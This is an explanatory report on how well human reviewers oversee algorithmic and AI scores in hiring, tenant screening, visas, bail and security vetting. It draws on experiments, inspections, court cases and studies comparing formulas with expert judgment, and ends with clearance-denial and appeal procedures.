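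| What the landlord saw | Clean report | Less serious record | More serious record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that a record existed | 92% | 74% | 73% |
| Full details, no score | 95% | 72% | 60% |
| Risk score, details behind a link | 95% | 62% | 39% |

Case details did not help applicants with less serious records. Landlords who were told that a judge had dismissed the case accepted about as many of these applicants as landlords who were told only that a record existed. Scores had a large effect. Compared with how each group treated clean reports, landlords were significantly less likely to accept applicants with either a "mid" or a "high" score. Landlords who did accept someone with a scored record also asked for a deposit that was larger by more than a third of a month's rent.

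According to So, the landlords showed automation bias. The "high" scores are weak evidence for this because they accurately marked felonies and eviction orders, so a landlord who took them seriously was not misreading the record. The "mid" scores are better evidence, since they made landlords warier of a dismissed case than reading about the dismissal did. Some of that extra wariness may come from reluctance to click a link. Most landlords in the sample also had ten or fewer units, and large landlords tend to rely more on software and fixed rules.

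The landlords' written comments help explain why details made so little difference. About half described a blanket policy on eviction records, and most did not distinguish between a landlord filing a case and a court ordering an eviction. Giving someone the court file won't help if they think every filing is an eviction.

### Choosing candidates with a biased assistant

Wilson and colleagues tested what happens when the recommendations are biased. They analyzed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. The names and club memberships of two candidates suggested that they were white, and those of two others suggested that they were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Separate raters had judged these four work histories about equally good. The fifth candidate was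 plainly unqualified, so anyone who avoided him had to choose two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

Participants did one round without help, then three with simulated recommendations. For the moderately biased recommendations, the researchers used the rates at which real language models favored white candidates, or reversed those rates. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant chose mostly white candidates.

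| Recommendations | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favor white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favor other candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only other candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants reproduced the software's preferences in both directions, and when its bias was moderate, their choices matched it almost exactly. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them. When the software recommended only non-white candidates for high-paid jobs, these participants became 44.6 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates. Hiring experience didn't appear to reduce the software's influence.

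The four qualified candidates were equally good, so following a recommendation was a harmless way to break a tie in any single round. The software never recommended the unqualified candidate, and the researchers discarded the 15 percent of rounds in which participants chose him, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people follow an obviously bad recommendation.

The experiment does show that reviewers can pass on a bias they have little chance of noticing. A participant saw only one or two biased rounds, and choosing two good white candidates and one good Black candidate doesn't look wrong by itself. The pattern appears only across many decisions, which a reviewer working through one file at a time never sees together.

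### Officials who caught wrong scores

Workers at a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A software fault had caused the tool to miscalculate some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a field study of the hotline, compared the scores workers saw with the ones the tool should have shown. It found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

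These workers knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's history in county records, so they could check the score against other evidence. Their job also gave them a reason to do so. The landlords in So's experiment had at most a few lines about a court case. But the hotline workers did not catch every wrong score, and assessing a child's safety is different from judging an applicant's character.

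The study also shows why an agency can learn little from an override rate alone. Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer overrides 100. If the reviewer chooses at random, about 10 of the overrides fix an error and 90 create one, so total errors rise to 180. If 60 fix an error and 40 create one, the total falls to 80. Overrides reduce total errors only when more than half of them are right, so an agency has to check whether they were right as well as count them.

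### The UK's red, amber and green visas

From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office sorted visa applications with a "streaming tool", which rated each one green, amber or red for risk based on a series of yes-or-no questions. Officers still decided every case. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017), a report by the UK's then independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, describes how the ratings affected their work.

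Managers in Croydon, in south London, expected an officer to decide 75 green, 35 amber or 25 red visit visa applications a day. Over seven and a half working hours, that allows six minutes for a green case, about 13 for an amber one and 18 for a red one. Amber and red cases also got extra checks, such as phone calls to an applicant's employer. In Istanbul, lower-grade staff could decide the safest cases. The average officer there was making up to 137 decisions a day in November 2016, or one about every three minutes.

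Croydon refused 3.6 percent of green applications in early 2017, 18.9 percent of amber ones and 51.4 percent of red ones. Officers approved nearly half of the red applications, so they clearly didn't treat the rating as an order to refuse. The tool may have been good at finding risky applications, but closer scrutiny also leads to more refusals. Suppose 10 percent of applicants in each of two groups have a false document, and officers find 80 percent of these in the group they examine closely but only 20 percent in the other. They will refuse 8 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second, even though false documents are equally common in both. The Home Office updated the tool with data on known immigration abuses and feedback from officers, so a difference produced by scrutiny alone could make the original ratings look correct.

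Managers also had to review decisions that went against the tool's rating, meaning green refusals and red approvals. Croydon had more than 3,600 of these in two months and five managers to check them. Managers did not have to review the roughly 13,000 green applications that officers approved. An officer who refused a green case therefore had to satisfy a manager, but one who wrongly approved it was unlikely to hear about the mistake. Bolt warned that officers might look for evidence that confirmed the rating and overlook evidence against it. When his inspectors disputed some decisions, managers appeared to cite the rating to justify them.

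Nationality was one factor in the rating. People with "suspect" nationalities got higher risk scores and were much more likely to be refused, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*, an account from the barristers who challenged the tool. Their client, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, argued that the tool was discriminatory and irrational. Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020) reported that the Home Office would stop using it on August 7, 2020. The Home Office did so before a court had ruled on the claim.

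ICIBI's *An inspection of overstayers* records that the Home Office now routes visa applications by complexity, using software that it insists is not a decision-making tool. Managers in Croydon had described the streaming tool similarly, as only an indicator of risk.

### A detention tool that could not recommend release

ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, changed its officers' choices more directly. Since about 2013 it has used software called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain people facing deportation. The software scored each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, then recommended detention or release. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had removed the release recommendation in 2017. After that, the software could recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor.

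Officers could still release someone, but they no longer had a software recommendation for release to point to if the person later committed a crime. In a 2020 lawsuit, the New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, which represents poor defendants, said that ICE's New York office had released about 47 percent of low-risk people before mid-2017 and about 3 percent afterward. The software change probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the Trump administration had also told ICE to detain more people.

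### When OPM thinks AI needs extra safeguards

US government policy sets out when a human reviewer makes AI safe enough to use without extra controls. An AI tool is "high-impact" if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone, including their access to a job. Agencies must take precautions with high-impact tools, such as testing them before deployment and monitoring them for harm. The policy presumes that AI used in pre-employment screening is high-impact, but an agency can document why a particular use is not.

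In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) tells agencies how to apply this policy. Kupor, who directs OPM, thinks agencies have been too cautious. He regards using AI to summarize an application or recommend an applicant as generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. He argues that the official's own review then justifies the decision, so the AI's output isn't a principal basis for it.

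Kupor does not think a human signature is enough by itself. A tool is high-impact if officials in practice ratify its output without reviewing the underlying record, if their reasons for an adverse recommendation merely restate the AI's, or if nobody can trace a score back to the hiring criteria and the applicant's answers. The official must have access to the source documents, and the agency must check the AI's accuracy by sampling.

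OPM argues for more AI partly because federal hiring is slow. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* says that filling a federal job takes 87 days on average, and that staff who try new tools risk being accused of misusing AI while other people get the benefit.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that clear guidance was generally a positive step, but he objected that a tool can greatly affect an outcome even if an agency doesn't class it as high-impact. He considered AI that evaluates job applicants the most striking example, because its summaries and recommendations will obviously influence who gets hired.

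The University of Washington participants would have met several of Kupor's conditions, because they had the source documents and made the choice themselves. Since the candidates were equally qualified, the participants could have defended almost any choice from the résumés without mentioning the AI. Each file would have looked fine on its own, but the AI's recommendations had changed a roughly even split into a nine-to-one preference.

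Kupor also expects that the official "would reach the same result on review of the source documents themselves." This is the right standard, but to check it, an agency would need to have other officials judge the same applications without the AI and compare the results. Reading the official's notes isn't enough. An agency can skip similar testing once it has decided that the tool is not high-impact. It could still run the comparison voluntarily, and OPM's model wording commits it to reconsider if an audit shows that human review isn't working.

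The experiments therefore support Anex-Ries's main objection. They don't prove that the extra precautions would work, although monitoring selection rates by race would have quickly exposed the bias in this experiment. Federal hiring officials may do better than these participants, since they may have more than four minutes and real applicants are rarely so evenly matched.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

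Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, thinks that rules requiring human review can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that most people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to bad recommendations, override good ones and have trouble judging how accurate the software is.

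Green also argues that the rules make flawed tools seem acceptable. An agency that might hesitate to let unreliable software decide who gets a job can buy it anyway and promise that a person will check the results. If the software makes a mistake, the vendor and the agency can blame the reviewer. The Lever reports that tenant screening companies, including SafeRent in court, already say that the landlord makes the decision.

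He would require the agency to show, before using a tool, that software is appropriate for the decision and that its proposed human review works, with evidence open to public scrutiny. By this standard, the Home Office would have needed evidence that officers with six minutes could catch a wrong green rating.

An agency may have to use a tool before it can collect realistic evidence about how people review its output, though a small trial would largely solve this problem. A strict standard could also keep an older process in place even when that process is slower and no fairer. A reviewer who catches few errors unprompted may still help an applicant who points one out, provided the reviewer has the authority to fix it. These are reasons to keep human review, but they don't justify using a tool that would be unacceptable without it.

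### Designs that improve review

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the software's recommendation can make them less likely to follow bad advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of slowing people down, such as making them wait for the AI's advice. People followed wrong advice less often than when the software displayed its advice with an explanation, though they still followed some of it. They also liked the slower designs less. An officer who reads the whole file first loses much of the time the software was supposed to save, so an agency might require this step only when the software recommends refusal.

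The evidence for explanations and training is weaker. In the research Wilson and colleagues review, explanations reduce overreliance in some settings but not others. In their own experiment, some participants first took a test of unconscious racial associations, similar to those in workplace bias training. Taking the test seemed to shift choices by about 13 percent against the usual stereotypes, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

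Agencies should also check decisions that agree with the software. Bolt told the Home Office to address the risk of officers wrongly approving green cases. Checking a random 1 percent of Croydon's green approvals would have added about 130 files in two months to the 3,600 decisions that managers already had to review. Ideally, the people doing these checks should not have worked with the tool. Karpinski describes a 2023 study in which people who had used a biased AI kept reproducing its bias after they stopped using it.

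An agency can also test reviewers by planting errors. In airport security, software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, and managers count how many the screeners catch. A vetting agency could mix in old files whose correct outcome it knows, each with a wrong recommendation attached. If reviewers corrected only 5 of 50, the agency would know that it needed to give them more time or better evidence, or stop using the tool for those decisions.

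## Whether people or machines judge applicants better

How free reviewers should be to overrule software depends on whether they judge applicants better than it does. Psychologists began comparing expert judgment with formulas decades before computers screened job applicants, and the experts have rarely been more accurate.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and a simple formula had predicted the same thing, such as students' grades or whether a prisoner would break parole. The experts were clearly more accurate in at most one of these studies.

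Grove and Meehl describe the two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, a person weighs the evidence informally, sometimes with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the evidence into a decision. An adjudicator who reads a whole file and forms a common-sense judgment uses the clinical method. SafeRent's score is mechanical, and so is a paper checklist that deducts points for each unpaid debt.

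Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behavior in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). Mechanical predictions were on average about 10 percent more accurate than those of experts. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two did about equally well. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and again found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

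When a formula and human judges do equally well, the formula is usually the better choice, because it costs less to use and gives the same answer every time. But researchers generally built these formulas from cases with known outcomes, so the results aren't evidence for a commercial score that its vendor has never checked against outcomes. The studies also compared ways of weighing evidence that someone had already collected, so they are little help in deciding who should collect it.

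### Why experts lose

People weigh the same facts differently from case to case. An officer might dismiss an old debt one day but worry about a similar one later that week, after reading a file about an embezzler.

Suppose an officer's ratings have a steady part, which reflects how much weight the officer usually gives to debts, arrests and so on, and a random part, which depends on mood, fatigue and the previous file. Suppose also that the steady part has a correlation of 0.4 with applicants' later conduct, and that if the officer rated the same files twice, the two sets of ratings would have a correlation of 0.5. The officer's actual ratings would then have a correlation with conduct of 0.4 × √0.5, or about 0.28. A formula that always applied the officer's usual weights would keep the full 0.4, so it would predict conduct better than the officer does from the same information.

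In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) found signs of this inconsistency among professional recruiters. They advertised three technology jobs in the United States and had applicants record answers to five standard interview questions. Four experienced recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool then scored the same 1,019 interviews on the same criteria. The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, while the AI read only transcripts.

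The recruiters' scores rose over the working day, although they received the interviews in random order. Their scores for the first answer also correlated at more than 0.8 with their scores for each later answer, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI. Some correlation is expected, since a person who answers one question well will probably answer the next one well too. But adding the recruiters' later scores to their first barely improved predictions of who would find a new job, which suggests that they had mostly made up their minds after the first answer.

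Meehl recognized that a person can sometimes know better than the formula. A formula might correctly predict that a professor goes to the movies every week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The hospital bills behind the $7,000 debt in the earlier example are a similar exception, and an officer who finds one should depart from the formula. However, people may think they have found an exception when they haven't.

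### Managers who overrule hiring tests

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, examined how often managers make better hires when they go against a job test's ratings of applicants. They studied 15 firms that hired low-skilled service workers and had introduced such a test, but still let managers hire whomever they liked.

The 131 locations in *Discretion in Hiring* adopted the test at different times, so the researchers could compare locations that had it with those that didn't yet. They mainly measured how long workers stayed, which matters in jobs that people leave quickly. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15 percent longer.

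The researchers then looked for exceptions, in which a manager hired someone with a lower rating while a higher-rated applicant was available. If managers made exceptions because they had noticed something important that the test missed, those who made exceptions most often should have ended up with better workers. Instead, their hires left sooner than those of other managers with similar applicants. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016) concludes that relying on the test identifies long-staying workers better than leaving the choice to managers.

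Hoffman and colleagues write that managers "appear" to hire against the test's recommendations. A highly rated applicant who had taken another job could look like someone the manager had passed over. The finding also concerns averages, so some of the exceptions managers made may have been excellent. Staying longer in a job also doesn't necessarily mean that a worker is more honest.

### What happened to the people who were refused

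All studies of this kind run into the same problem as tenant scores, because nobody finds out how refused applicants would have behaved.

| | Would behave well | Would behave badly |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared | Visible as a good outcome | Visible as a miss, if someone discovers it |
| Refused | A false alarm that nobody sees | A correct refusal that nobody can confirm |

Nobody can therefore count false alarms directly, whether an officer or a program made the decisions, and this makes the two hard to compare. Suppose an officer refused 100 of 1,000 applicants, and a program tested later on the same files would also have refused 100. They agree on 60. The program would have refused 40 people whom the officer cleared, and the agency knows that 10 of these later committed misconduct.

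To know whether the program is better, the agency would also need to know about the 40 people whom the officer refused but the program would have cleared. Switching to the program would have prevented 10 cases of misconduct. It would also have allowed 5 cases if 5 of those 40 people would have committed misconduct, or 35 if 35 would have. The agency's records are consistent with either number.

Hoffman and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing the average worker hired under each approach, which doesn't require knowing what happened to rejected applicants. The comparison shows which approach led to better hires on average, but not how many good applicants each one rejected. To learn about rejected applicants, researchers have to find people whom one decision-maker refused, or would have refused, and another accepted.

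### Strict and lenient bail judges

Bail hearings offer a way to compare human and machine judgment. After an arrest, an American judge may have to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based on a prediction of what they would do if released. But nobody can see whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on records from New York City. Their data covered about 758,000 defendants whom judges had considered for release before trial between 2008 and 2013. The main outcome was whether released defendants missed a court date. The researchers used differences in strictness between judges who saw similar defendants.

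Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and strict judges release 80. The researchers can use the algorithm to pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judges' 90 and treat them as jailed. That leaves 80 released defendants whose outcomes are known. If fewer of them missed court than did the strict judges' 80, the algorithm's choices of whom to jail were better than the strict judges'. The researchers can't test the algorithm's choices to release people whom judges jailed, because no one knows how those people would have behaved if released.

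In the researchers' simulation, the algorithm did better than the judges. It could have cut missed court dates by about 25 percent while jailing the same number of people, or jailed about 42 percent fewer people with no more missed dates. These figures are less certain than the comparison of strict and lenient judges because they rely on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved, based on released defendants with similar records.

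Kleinberg and colleagues found similar results in national data. They also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior, and concluded that judges tend to treat "noise" as a signal. One example might be a defendant's manner in court. But judges may have good reasons that the algorithm ignores, such as protecting a frightened witness from a defendant who would certainly turn up for trial.

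That study simulated what an algorithm could have done. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a 2023 working paper by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied judges who received an algorithm's recommendations and could override them. It found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of relevant information that it didn't have.

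The child abuse hotline workers in Allegheny County did better, but they were catching the results of a software fault. Noticing that a score makes no sense is easier than making better predictions than a formula that works. Their success is a good argument for letting reviewers catch malfunctions, but the bail results suggest that it would be a mistake to let every reviewer follow a hunch. An agency with enough cases could find out which of its officers belong in the successful 10 percent and give them more discretion.

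### Following applicants to other jobs

Researchers can also look for missing outcomes in other sources. A year after the applications, Avery and colleagues searched LinkedIn for all their applicants, including those nobody had recommended hiring, and found about 80 percent of them.

The AI scores predicted which applicants had found a new job or role better than the recruiters' scores did. About 44 percent of the applicants had found one. An applicant whose AI score was one standard deviation higher was 7.2 percentage points more likely to have found one, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. When the researchers used both scores together, the recruiters' scores added almost nothing to the prediction.

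The AI tool was trained to reproduce human experts' ratings of more than 125,000 interviews, yet it predicted better than the recruiters. That would make sense if much of the trouble with human ratings is inconsistency.

Even so, the AI score explained only about 2 percent of the variation in who found a new job, and the recruiters' score explained 0.6 percent. Neither would justify much confidence about a particular applicant. The difference between the two scores was only marginally significant for finding a new job. It was clearer for the seniority of applicants' jobs, but the researchers had not registered that outcome in advance.

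Some of the employers who later considered these applicants may have used the same AI tool, since more than 60 percent of the Fortune 100 companies use the platform that supplied it. If so, a high score could have helped applicants get hired even if it measured nothing useful. Finding work is also a weak sign of character, since a charming fraudster may get a job easily.

LinkedIn data could also show little about the many applicants who dropped out before anyone could score their answers. Only 40 percent of applicants invited to a recorded interview completed it, while 68 percent of a small group completed a live one. In another hiring experiment, *Better Together* (2025), 1,108 of 4,323 applicants completed an AI interview. Applicants who finish one may want the job more, so an employer that compared them with everyone else might credit the AI with results that came from their motivation.

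### Police recruits whose refusals a panel reversed

London's Metropolitan Police is a rare case in which the later conduct of people refused by human vetting officers is known. Between 2019 and 2023, an internal panel overturned 114 vetting refusals, partly to improve diversity. Of those people, 25 later committed misconduct or were accused of a crime, according to The Straits Times' *London police failed to vet thousands of recruits*. One was Cliff Mitchell, whom vetting officers had refused because of an earlier allegation that he had raped a child. He joined the force in 2020 and was later convicted of rape.

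The 25 are 22 percent of the 114. The Independent's *Two serial rapists among police officers not properly vetted* reports that the force failed to vet 5,073 people properly, including these 114, and that 131 of the 5,073, less than 3 percent, committed crimes or misconduct. The two counts may use slightly different definitions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the vetting officers had noticed real warning signs.

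The other 89 people had no such record, but that doesn't prove their refusals were false alarms, because they had only a few years to get into trouble and police misconduct can go unreported. The panel presumably also picked the applicants it thought most deserving, so a typical refused applicant may be riskier than they were. Even if the true figure were 22 percent, a police force would be right to turn these applicants down as a group, though a landlord deciding whether someone will pay the rent might accept that level of risk.

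An organization could get better evidence by accepting a small random share of the applicants just below its threshold and seeing how they behave. A landlord or a call center could do this at modest cost, but an intelligence agency or a police force could hardly hire people it suspects just to collect data.

### AI as the interviewer

Most of the earlier studies were about whether a formula should weigh the evidence. Voice AI can now also collect the evidence by talking to the applicant. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a test of this with a company that recruits customer service workers in the Philippines.

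Over three months in 2025, the company received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. The AI identified itself at the start of the call. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the results and decided whether to make an offer.

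*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, notes that the main comparison covers 53,660 applications. The percentages in the table are shares of everyone assigned to each interviewer.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

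Out of every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews therefore led to about 54 workers who lasted a month, compared with about 46 for the human interviews. The extra offers didn't lower the quality of hires, at least by this measure. About 56 percent of the applicants who got an offer after an AI interview were still at work a month into the job, compared with 53 percent after a human one. In a survey, 61 percent of the company's own recruiters had predicted that the AI would conduct worse interviews.

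In the transcripts, half of the AI's interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones, and human recruiters ended interviews early much more often. These differences may explain some of the AI's advantage. In a revised version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no drop in the productivity of the workers hired, and attribute the improvement to more consistent interviews that still responded to individual applicants. The inconsistency that makes people worse at weighing evidence also affects what they ask in interviews.

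In 5 percent of the AI's interviews the applicant refused to go on talking to a machine, and in 7 percent the AI had technical problems. The study covers one kind of entry-level job at one company in one country. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian said that voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles. Jabarian and Henkel disclose that he accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruiting company after the study.

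The experiment supports using AI to ask standard questions. It doesn't show that AI judges applicants better, because people made every hiring decision. An investigator who asks a neighbor about an applicant's drinking has a harder task than an interviewer asking standard questions, since the neighbor has no job to gain by answering and may need persuading to talk.

### Human review that exists only on paper

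The studies above compare software with people who were actually doing the work. Vetting agencies don't always manage that.

USIS, a private contractor, carried out background investigations for the Office of Personnel Management from 1996 to 2014. Its contract required it to review the quality of each investigation before handing it over. The government accused it of "dumping" or "flushing" cases, which meant declaring them complete without reviewing all the reports in them. According to Federal News Network, the lawsuit alleged that USIS did this with at least 665,000 cases between March 2008 and September 2012, about 40 percent of its investigations in that period.

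A computer program automatically released USIS's background check cases so that the company could meet its revenue targets, according to the allegations in Government Executive's *Top Contractor for Background Checks Charged With Fraud* (2014). If that is true, software replaced human reviewers years ago without the government's knowledge, and it did no reviewing. CBS News' *Snowden background check company accused of defrauding gov't* adds that the government paid USIS $11.7 million in performance awards from 2008 to 2010.

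The government also alleged that USIS dumped fewer cases when it expected an audit. In a 2010 email quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, an employee wrote, "We do not want the customer to see this." USIS said that it had appointed new leaders, strengthened its oversight and cooperated with the investigation. The case was settled in 2015 without a court finding USIS liable, and the company and its parent gave up at least $30 million that they claimed the government owed them.

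Applicants may still have been investigated even if their files skipped the final review, and a government adjudicator still had to decide each case. But adjudicators were relying on a review that may never have happened. Comparing the later records of people whose files were reviewed with those of people whose files weren't would give some idea of how useful the review was.

Police vetting in England and Wales had a different problem. Officers often reviewed the file but still made a decision that was hard to defend. In 2022 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, examined 725 vetting files for *An inspection of vetting, misconduct, and misogyny in the police service*. It agreed with most of the decisions to grant clearance but considered 131 of them, or 18 percent, "questionable at best". Some of the people cleared had criminal records, large debts or relatives in organized crime, and others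 had given the vetting unit false or incomplete information.

The 18 percent measures disagreement between two groups of people, and the inspectors may have been wrong about some of the 131. It also doesn't measure how many suitable applicants the forces turned away. A later check found 13 cases of concern in 300 files, according to Professional Security's *Inspectorate on police vetting cases of concern*. The lower rate looks like an improvement, although the two samples may not be comparable. In February 2026, HMICFRS's *Durham Constabulary’s vetting and counter-corruption arrangements are inadequate* criticized the force for an understaffed vetting unit, among other failings.

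A simple software rule that stopped any file with a criminal record or an unchecked reference would have made it harder to clear the person without a second look. But the reviewer could still have made the wrong decision, and managers under pressure to fill posts could have switched the rule off. The Metropolitan Police chose to depart from national vetting guidelines while it was trying to recruit 4,557 officers, and left the references of 17,355 officers and staff unchecked or only partly checked.

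A fair test should therefore compare software with vetting as staff actually do it, including when they are shorthanded. Comparing it with a thorough investigation that few applicants receive makes the software look worse than it is. The software should also be tested as it is actually used, without credit for careful human review that a vendor only advertises.

### Spies, unrecorded facts and unfairness

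The case for formulas is strongest when the outcome is common, someone records it, and the formula has the relevant facts. Missed court dates and short stays in a job meet these conditions reasonably well, but selling secrets does not. If one cleared person in 10,000 sold secrets, an agency that followed 200,000 people and caught everyone who did would have about 20 cases. If an officer had flagged 8 of the 20 and a program 12, the difference could easily be luck. The tests of the government's automatic clearance rules provided even less evidence, because they included only a handful of unfavorable cases.

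People also have an advantage when they can learn relevant facts that are missing from the records, as the best bail judges seem to have done. This is a good reason for officers to keep gathering evidence. They can then enter their findings in a standard form and let a formula weigh them, at least for outcomes the formula has a good record of predicting.

A method can also be accurate without being fair. The AI tool that Avery and colleagues tested shortlisted more women and more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did. Men made up 42 percent of the tool's top tenth of applicants and 63 percent of the recruiters'. In the Philippine experiment, 3.3 percent of surveyed applicants reported gender discrimination after an AI interview, compared with 6 percent after a human one, although only 14 percent of those invited completed the survey. These results are encouraging for AI, since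 the alternative is human judgment, which has its own biases.

But the averages can hide differences in how groups are treated. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of a partly automated public employment service that covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Overall, the system treated groups about equally, but the auditor found differences when dividing the results by salary, age and combinations of characteristics.

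## What a refused applicant is told and can challenge

Every method of judging applicants refuses some suitable people. Their options depend on what the organization tells them and whether anyone has to consider their reply. In the United States, both vary widely. An engineer who is about to lose a security clearance gets a list of allegations and can contest them before a judge. An applicant rejected over a background report gets a copy and a chance to correct it. An applicant ranked near the bottom by an algorithm may get a form email or no reply.

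### Denial of a clearance

The Defense Department gives the fullest hearing to people who work for its contractors. Its procedure has five main steps:

1. If an adjudicator can't clear the applicant, the government sends a statement of reasons, which sets out each allegation in as much detail as national security permits. The applicant with $7,000 of hospital bills might read that she owes a named creditor that amount, and that this raises a concern under Guideline F.
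2. She has 20 days to answer in writing and under oath. She must admit or deny each allegation, and she can attach her receipts and ask for a hearing.
3. If she doesn't want a hearing, a government lawyer sends her the evidence and she has 30 days to respond. A judge then decides from the documents.
4. If she does want one, a judge from the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) hears the case. She can bring a lawyer at her own expense, call witnesses and cross-examine the government's. The government has to produce evidence for any allegation she denies, and she has to persuade the judge that the facts in her favor outweigh the concern.
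5. The judge issues a written decision, and the losing side has 15 days to file a notice of appeal. DOHA's Appeal Board looks for errors in the decision and accepts no new evidence, so a receipt that she forgot to bring to the hearing can't help her there.

Military personnel and civilian employees also get written reasons and a chance to reply. They can appeal to a Personnel Security Appeals Board in their branch of the military. They can also appear in person before a DOHA judge, but the judge has traditionally only made a recommendation to that board.

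According to DCSA, an employer may request reconsideration of a refused applicant one year after the final decision if the applicant needs access to classified information. The applicant must document that the problem has been resolved or sufficiently mitigated. Someone who lost their job along with the clearance may have no employer to make the request.

This procedure also limits software's role in a refusal. An automated alert may start the case, but the government has to turn it into an allegation about the applicant's conduct, such as an unpaid debt or an arrest. She can answer that allegation without knowing how the software works.

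### Greene and Egan

The right to a hearing owes a lot to William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who ran a company that did work for the Navy. In 1953 the Navy Secretary withdrew his access to classified information over alleged Communist associations. The company had to let him go, and he couldn't find other work in his field.

Greene attributed the alleged left-wing associations to his former wife and explained that he had met Soviet officials to sell his company's products. But the government called no witnesses at his hearings, and the review boards relied on confidential reports that he was not allowed to read, from people he could not question.

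In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for Greene. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that when the government seriously harms someone and its case depends on facts, it must disclose its evidence "so that he has an opportunity to show that it is untrue". He was especially concerned about testimony from people who might misremember or bear a grudge. The Court held only that neither Congress nor the president had authorized the Pentagon to deny these protections in clearance cases. It didn't decide whether the Constitution required them.

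President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which still governs contractor cases. It generally lets applicants cross-examine people who have made statements against them on disputed matters, with exceptions, including one for intelligence informants whose identities the government needs to protect.

*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) limited what anyone outside the responsible agency can do about a clearance decision. Thomas Egan was a laborer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of convictions for assault and for illegally possessing a gun, and because he had left two earlier gun convictions off his application. He also admitted to a past drinking problem. Egan replied that the convictions were old, that he had paid his debt to society and that alcohol had not been a problem for years.

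Egan lost his job because he had no clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals. The Supreme Court ruled five to three that the board could check whether the Navy had really denied the clearance and had followed the required procedures, but not whether the denial was justified. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about someone's future behavior, and that the law leaves it to agencies with the necessary expertise.

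Clearance applicants can therefore argue about whether an old conviction still reflects their character, but the people who decide nearly always work for the executive branch. DOHA's judges work for the Defense Department. They do rule against the government, as Judge Heiny did in the case of the nine creditors, but an applicant who loses on the merits can't normally get a court to weigh the evidence again.

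### Refusal over a background report

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer must tell the applicant in a separate document that it plans to order a background report, and get written permission before ordering it. If the employer may reject an applicant because of something in the report, it must first send the applicant a copy and a summary of their rights. The act doesn't specify how long the employer must then wait before deciding, but many wait about five business days.

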